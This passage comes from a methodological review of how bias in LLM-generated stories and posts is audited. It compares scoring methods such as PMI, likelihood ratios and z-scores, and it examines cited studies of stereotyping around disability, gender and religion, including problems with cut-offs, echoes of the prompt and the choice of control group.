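Monroe and colleagues tried an equivalent penalty on the Senate speeches. In the abortion debate, it left only a few prominent words, such as "babi" and "kill" for Republicans and "women" and "decis" for Democrats. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no party difference, it left almost no prominent words.

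The full model used by Stańczak and colleagues also gives each word separate deviations for positive, negative and neutral uses, guided by lists of words rated for sentiment. The results resembled those from plain PMI. "Divorced" and "beautiful" were among the top words for women, and "bold" and "independent" for men. But "misty" and "agriculture" appeared for women too, and "hilly" and "bottled" for men. One reason may be that Stańczak and colleagues averaged their results over several penalty strengths, including zero. They left non-binary politicians out of this model because there were too few.

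A penalty cannot correct for a single person who dominates the counts. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, give the example of a prominent Somali woman who is mentioned so often that "Somalian" could seem associated with women. They therefore counted how many politicians each word described, rather than how often it occurred. They also required a count of at least three for each gender, which would exclude an expression like D.

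### Choosing a score

A z-score, like a likelihood ratio, is usually better for filtering expressions than for ranking them. In the table, the smoothed score adds 5 to each count, and the z-score uses the pooled prior.

| Score | Ranking of the five expressions | What it favours | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bias score | D, C, A and B tied, E | rare expressions | to report the size of a difference when both counts are large |
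| Smoothed bias score | D, A, B, C, E | high ratios with moderate counts, depending on the amount added | to rank expressions for reading |
| nPMI gap | D, C, A, B, E | expressions missing from one group, then other rare ones, though less than the raw score | to find a mixture of rare and common expressions to inspect |
| Likelihood ratio (G²) | D, A, E, B, C | frequent expressions | to filter out weak evidence when occurrences are spread over many texts |
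| z-score with a prior | A, D, E, B, C | frequent expressions, especially those that are rare in the reference text | to filter when there are many zero counts and a suitable reference text |

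## What a high score shows and what it does not

When an expression passes these filters, the auditor knows that the model uses it more often for one group, but not why, or whether the difference harms anyone. The audit of Spanish stories by Desimone and Alonso Alemany is a useful case to follow in full because it uses the plain bias score and ends with passages for people to read and judge.

### One audit, from prompts to passages

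Desimone and Alonso Alemany had Llama 3.3 70B write stories from minimal pairs, such as a blind Ana and an Ana with glasses. They then merged word sequences that have the same lemmas. One merged expression covers "enfrentó varios obstáculos" ("faced several obstacles"), "obstáculos que había enfrentado" ("obstacles that she had faced") and four other variants.

They kept an expression with one content word only if it occurred at least 40 times. The minimum was 20 for two content words, 15 for three and 10 for four. Longer expressions get a lower minimum because they are rarer but easier to interpret. However, the lower minimum also lets in the least reliable scores. Finally, they dropped every expression with a score between −0.5 and 0.5.

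The last step ranks passages instead of expressions. Each candidate is three sentences long, comes from a story about a disabled character and has a disability term in its middle sentence. Its score is the sum of the bias scores of the expressions in it:

Score(passage) = Σ bias score(expression)

An expression that occurs twice counts twice. A sequence that is wholly inside a longer one doesn't count separately. The largest finite score in the analysis replaces any infinite score.

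The highest-scoring passage, in which Ana's determination makes her an inspiration to many, contains 13 of the expressions that Desimone and Alonso Alemany kept.

| Expression | Approximate meaning | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| determinación y el adecuado | determination and the right | 4.42 |
| adecuado apoyo | the right support | 4.42 |
| barreras que pueda | barriers that she may | 4.42 |
| inclusivo y accesible | inclusive and accessible | 4.42 |
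| cualquier persona puede superar | anyone can overcome | 3.38 |
| convirtió en una inspiración | turned into an inspiration | 1.57 |
| seven others, such as "alcanzar sus metas" | reach their goals | 0.74 to 1.13 |

These scores add up to 29.4. The passage about Juan in the park contains only four of the expressions, including "shared laughs" and "enjoy the scenery", and their scores add up to −2.8.

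Desimone and Alonso Alemany say that Ana's passage may be problematic and that its expressions suggest inspiration porn. They call the study a proof of concept and concede that some merged expressions mix different meanings. They leave for future work whether the method works on other kinds of text and how to include expert judgement. The paper reports no expert ratings and doesn't give the number of stories.

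### What the cut-off lets through

The cut-off of 0.5 is low, roughly the standard deviation of the scores that Desimone and Alonso Alemany got when they divided the texts at random. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the expressions that the model uses equally often for both groups will pass the cut-off.

The cut-off is also stricter for common expressions than for rare ones. The next table gives the chance that an expression with no true difference passes it, assuming natural logarithms, equal amounts of text and independent occurrences.

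| Total occurrences | Smallest split that passes | Chance of passing, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 3 | 34% |
| 15 | 10 to 5 | 30% |
| 20 | 13 to 7 | 26% |
| 40 | 25 to 15 | 15% |
| 100 | 63 to 37 | 1% |

An expression with four content words that just reaches its minimum count is more than twice as likely to pass by chance as a single word that just reaches its own minimum. If the scores use base-2 logarithms, about half of the expressions that occur 20 times would pass.

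Doubling the cut-off to 1 would remove all four expressions in Juan's passage, the strongest of which scores −0.97. Some of them may be common enough for a small difference to be reliable, but the paper prints scores without counts, so a reader can't check.

The evidence for "turned into an inspiration" is stronger. The expression has two content words, so it must have occurred at least 20 times. Its score of 1.57 is therefore at least 2.6 standard errors from zero if the score uses natural logarithms, or 2.1 if it uses base 2. This would be weak evidence for an expression picked out of thousands, but critics of inspiration porn had described this pattern long before the audit.

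### Four scores of 4.42

Four expressions in Ana's passage score 4.42, although expressions with different counts rarely have the same score to two decimal places. The paper doesn't explain the tie. A likely reason is that at least three of the four never occurred in the control stories and received the largest finite score in place of an infinite one.

In natural logarithms, a score of 4.42 means that an expression is 83 times as common for disabled characters. If the inference about zero counts is right, the evidence supports a much smaller claim. If one of these expressions occurred 20 times, always in stories about disabled characters, the 95% interval for its ratio, calculated as for D, would start at about 4.9. Adding 5 to each count would give the expression a score of 1.61. The replacement value, by contrast, depends on whichever other expression has the largest finite score.

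The four tied expressions supply 60 per cent of the passage's total. Some words also count twice. "Adecuado" belongs to both "determinación y el adecuado" and "adecuado apoyo", and neither expression contains the other. The five words "determinación y el adecuado apoyo" therefore contribute 8.84 points, or 30 per cent of the total.

Desimone and Alonso Alemany cite "anyone can overcome", "turned into an inspiration" and "reach their goals" as signs of inspiration porn. Together these expressions contribute only 20 per cent of the passage's score. The passage reads like inspiration porn, but it ranks first largely because of phrases about support, barriers and accessibility.

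The ranking can also miss what the stories about disabled characters leave out. If Llama called characters with glasses "reliable" but never applied the word to disabled characters, no candidate passage would contain it, because every candidate comes from a story about a disabled character. Ranking passages from the control stories as well would fix this.

### Differences that come with the group's circumstances

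A phrase like "inclusive and accessible" has an innocent explanation. Blind people face barriers at work that people with glasses mostly don't, so a realistic story may mention those barriers. Desimone and Alonso Alemany's filter for expected terms did not remove the phrases about access.

A high bias score doesn't necessarily mean that an expression should be removed. Some stories about blind characters can realistically mention accessibility, but if every work meeting becomes a lesson about inclusion, the character has little room to be anything else. The bias score can be equally high in both cases, so the auditor also needs the share of stories that contain the phrase. Comparing permanent wheelchair users with characters who have a broken leg could also help. Both need ramps and lifts, so a phrase that is still far more common in stories about permanent wheelchair users probably reflects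 more than practical needs.

*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* tries to automate this decision, using concepts instead of words. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads each story and lists each character's main characteristics. It splits compound descriptions into simple ones, such as "conversational" and "laid-back", and a second program merges those with similar meanings. After the statistical tests, Qwen3-32B removes any concept that is true of only one group by definition, such as "female".

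When the researchers checked samples by hand, 93 per cent of the extracted concepts were correct, and the filter made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. But the filter tests only whether a concept could also apply to people outside the group. It kept "practices meditation" in the results for Buddhist characters because people of other religions can meditate too. Meditation is still a common Buddhist practice, and few readers would call a single mention of it a stereotype.

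Le Jeune and colleagues separated the question of harm from the statistics. Each of their prompts fixed one trait of the main character, and they tested which other traits the model added. They kept a pairing if it passed a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons and the added trait was at least twice as common as expected. They call the ratio of observed to expected frequency the lift. Its natural logarithm is the PMI, so a lift of 2 is a PMI of 0.69.

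With the ten languages pooled, this produced 784 pairings across 23 models. Many were ordinary, such as children being students and farm workers living in the countryside. Others were familiar stereotypes. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often, and ten made high-income characters disproportionately Jewish.

Requiring significance as well as a minimum ratio is sound, but a very large lift still needs the same caution as a very large PMI. The online summary by Le Jeune and colleagues lists a lift of 116.7 between being a child and being asexual for one model. The stories probably contain very few asexual characters. If so, a handful of them could produce a ratio that large.

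A high score for one demographic trait can also come from another trait that the model associates with it. In English, the models linked Christian characters with several attributes that raters considered harmful stereotypes, such as having little education. Le Jeune and colleagues think this happened because the models often imagined a Christian as a working-class Latin American immigrant. If so, the high score reflects a real association, but the stereotype may be about immigrants rather than Christians. Their method can't separate the two. An auditor could try to do so by specifying both religion and background in the prompt and comparing, for example, Christian and Muslim characters from the same country and social class.

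### Words that come from the prompt

Models repeat words from their instructions, including words other than the name of the group. Bombieri and colleagues asked for posts by people with a disability about "the experiences related to your disability". The matching prompt for people without a stated disability said "the experiences related to your status", and "status" became one of the ten most distinctive words for that group.

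The mistake carried over when a language model sorted the distinctive words into themes and put "status" under work and career, along with "wait", "late" and "hit". Bombieri and colleagues reviewed the themes by hand and concluded that the models associate careers more with people who have no disability. "Career", "profession" and "productivity" are also in that theme and support the conclusion, but the full list makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

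For personas with a disability, the top words included "disability", "cerebral" and "palsy", all of which were in the prompts. Bombieri and colleagues kept only words from a dictionary of emotional terms, so these words also entered their comparison of emotional tone. They found that 39 per cent of the emotions attached to the distinctive words for disabled personas were negative, against 21 per cent for the others. Repeating the comparison without the words from the prompts would show how much of this gap remains.

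Islam used a longer prompt, which asked for a 50-word climate message for a given age group, gender and US region. Each model wrote 220 messages for men and 220 for women, with the same mixture of ages, regions and themes. Llama 3.3's top ten adjectives still included "midwest" and "southeast" for men, and "northeastern" and "southern" for women. GPT-4o's list for women included "senior" and "southwest", and Mistral's included "renewable", which was in every prompt. Since ages and regions were matched, differences in them can't explain these words. Chance, or a choice between forms such as "southeast" and "southeastern", is a more likely cause, which casts doubt on the other words in the lists.

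Word-category scores can also reflect forms of address. Islam's "masculine" category includes "man", "guy" and "dude", and the "feminine" one includes "woman", "lady" and "girl", so a message that opens by greeting men scores as masculine whatever else it contains. GPT-4o's odds ratio of 2.01 for masculine words may partly measure how often it addressed its readers by gender.

That figure comes from a smaller experiment without regions or themes, in which each model wrote only 16 messages, four for each age group. Each set of four totals about 200 words. The odds ratio of 18.74 for words about energy in Mistral's messages to young adults is based on that amount of text. Islam describes this experiment as a diagnostic baseline and treats the larger one as the main test.

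The result for certainty in the larger experiment is more convincing. Islam scored each message by comparing words such as "will" and "must" with words such as "might" and "could". Messages for men scored higher in all three models, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.0035. None of these words names a gender, and the test treats each message as one unit, so neither an echo of the prompt nor repetition within a message explains the difference.

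Ostrow and Lopez had 50 texts for each group, and their lists of words with the highest odds ratios show both problems. "Gender" stood out for non-binary people, "sexuality" for bisexual people and "woman" for lesbians, but these words come from the group's name or its definition. GPT-3.5's top words were "dragon" for men and "mountains" for lesbians, which may come from a few plots.

Besides the words that name the group, an auditor can mark any other words in the ranking that also appear in the prompt, including those used for both groups. If words repeated from the prompt might hide a real pattern, the auditor can reword the prompt and run it again. "Status" would probably drop out of the ranking if the prompt asked about "your life", while "career" should stay if the association is real.

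### When the control group creates the contrast

The posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected show how much the choice of comparison set can change a finding. They had 1,080 model-written posts by disabled personas, 1,080 by personas with no stated disability, and 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they had a disability. They used the z-score of Monroe and colleagues to compare the first set with each of the other two. In the next table, a positive score means that the word was more typical of the disabled personas.

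| Word | Disabled personas compared with Reddit | Disabled personas compared with other personas |
|---|---|---|
| inspire | 4.4 | −4.2 |
| excited | 9.6 | −7.2 |
| passionate | 7.2 | −8.1 |
| proud | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| strength | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| victory | 4.6 | 3.0 |

"Inspire" appears to be associated with disabled people when the control is Reddit, but with everyone else when the control is another persona. The models write cheerfully about almost anybody, so much of the contrast with Reddit is between model-written and human-written posts. Separating this effect from that of disability would require Reddit posts by people without disabilities. "Proud", "strength" and "victory" are better evidence because they stand out in both comparisons.

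The result for "inspire" seems to conflict with the Spanish stories, where disabled characters become an inspiration. The studies differ in language, model and type of text. The word also has several uses, since someone can post about looking for inspiration or be held up as an inspiration to others. The merged Spanish phrase "turned into an inspiration" excludes the first use, while a count of single words combines both uses.

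With more than two groups, the formula can also hide which group is unusual. For each concept, *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* takes the number of stories in which a group has it, subtracts the lowest number for any other group, and divides by the group's total. It counts a score above zero as an association if a chi-squared test is also significant.

Suppose a concept appears in 30 of 100 stories for each of three groups and in 10 of 100 for a fourth. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.001, and each of the first three groups gets a score of 0.2. The method reports three associations, although the simplest description is that the model rarely uses the concept for the fourth group. A similar pattern may explain why the published results link "nostalgic" with both white and Asian characters in stories about art and leisure, and "anxious" with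 both in stories about law and policy.

The number of associations also depends on the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B's ordinary stories about two characters yielded 277 associations for women and 167 for men. With prompts for stories about difficulties and conflict, these rose to 524 and 329, and words such as "frustrated" appeared. Such prompts can reveal patterns that don't show up in cheerful stories, but the results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter those patterns.

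### Praise and hardship

Favourable wording is harder to judge than an insult. Nearly all the posts by disabled personas were positive, from 96.4 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99.7 per cent for GPT-4o mini, while 53 per cent of the Reddit posts were negative. The words that distinguished the Reddit posts included "doctor", "job", "money" and "unemployed", which shows that the models left out subjects many disabled people write about. The Reddit posts can't be used to measure how disabled people feel in general, because Reddit may overrepresent people who are looking for help and one of the six forums was about depression.

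Bombieri and colleagues also noticed that the disabled personas tended to describe a challenge, then personal growth, then acceptance, while the other personas mostly described a pleasant day, with a hike or a pasta dinner. Both plots are flattering, but only the first centers a person's life on one trait. Ana's passage follows the first plot, from obstacles to success to inspiring others.

Bombieri and colleagues complain that the models leave hardship out. Ostrow and Lopez make what seems to be the opposite complaint, that the models put too much in. In the stories they discuss, a lesbian character faces discrimination throughout her life, and villagers call a bisexual character a deviant. They argue that such stories present pain as the most typical part of these people's lives, even in fiction, where anything could happen.

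The two complaints are compatible because in both cases the model gives members of a group much the same story. One inspiring or persecuted character does not mislead a reader, but real people's lives vary more than these stories do. The auditor can measure this sameness by counting how many stories about the group follow the same plot and comparing the result with the control stories.

### Who decides what is harmful

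In most of these audits, the researchers themselves interpreted the words. They usually know the literature on stereotypes, but they also know what they hope to find, and a list of 50 words gives them many to choose from.

Ostrow and Lopez used the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent people think a group is. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick found in 2007 that groups rated low on both tend to face contempt, neglect and harassment. Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people how society sees seven groups, and the answers rated non-binary people lowest. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave a similar ordering when asked the same questions.

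This links a portrayal to harm through published evidence as well as the researcher's opinion. The link is indirect because the earlier research was about how people already see a group, not what happens after they read a story. The generated stories also matched the survey less closely than the models' direct answers did, so the strongest evidence comes from the less realistic task.

Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each pairing of traits reinforced a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked separately whether the pairing was common in real life, because a true pattern can still be harmful to repeat. About eight people rated each pairing, and pairings with a median rating of at least 4 counted as harmful. Of the 784 pairings, 118 met this threshold, and every model produced between 20 and 45 of them.

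Raters can disagree considerably about a pairing that is labelled "harmful". The pairing of low income with insecure work has this label although its average rating is 3.0, the middle of the scale. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would produce this result, since their median is 4 and their average is 3. The raters read only a one-sentence summary of each pairing, not the stories. About 90 per cent of them were white, and Le Jeune and colleagues expect that the raters missed some stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognize.

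Language models are cheaper than human raters but a doubtful substitute for them. When the 23 models rated the same pairings, their average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, age and religion as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. Income and education were also among the traits for which the models produced the most harmful pairings, so a model checking its own stories would tend to be too lenient on two of the traits where harmful pairings were most common.

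These were also the newest models in any audit described here, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the other audits used models from 2024 or 2025, so their word lists may not apply to current ones. But Le Jeune and colleagues found no sign that more capable models produce fewer harmful pairings, which is a reason not to assume that newer releases will fix the problem.

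People who belong to the group can judge details that outsiders overlook. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people with the relevant disability marked ableist ideas in short stories by GPT-4o. The stories covered seven kinds of disability, including autism and reduced mobility. Before the main study, three people with each disability read the drafts, and the researchers generated new ones until at least two of the three found ableism. This gave the participants suitable material, but the study therefore can't show how often GPT-4o writes ableist stories.

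An audit that ranks passages could give such readers a mix of high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen passages, instead of stories selected in advance, and hide the scores from them. If they found harm in the high-scoring passages no more often than in the random ones, the ranking would reflect differences in wording, but not the ones that matter to the people described.
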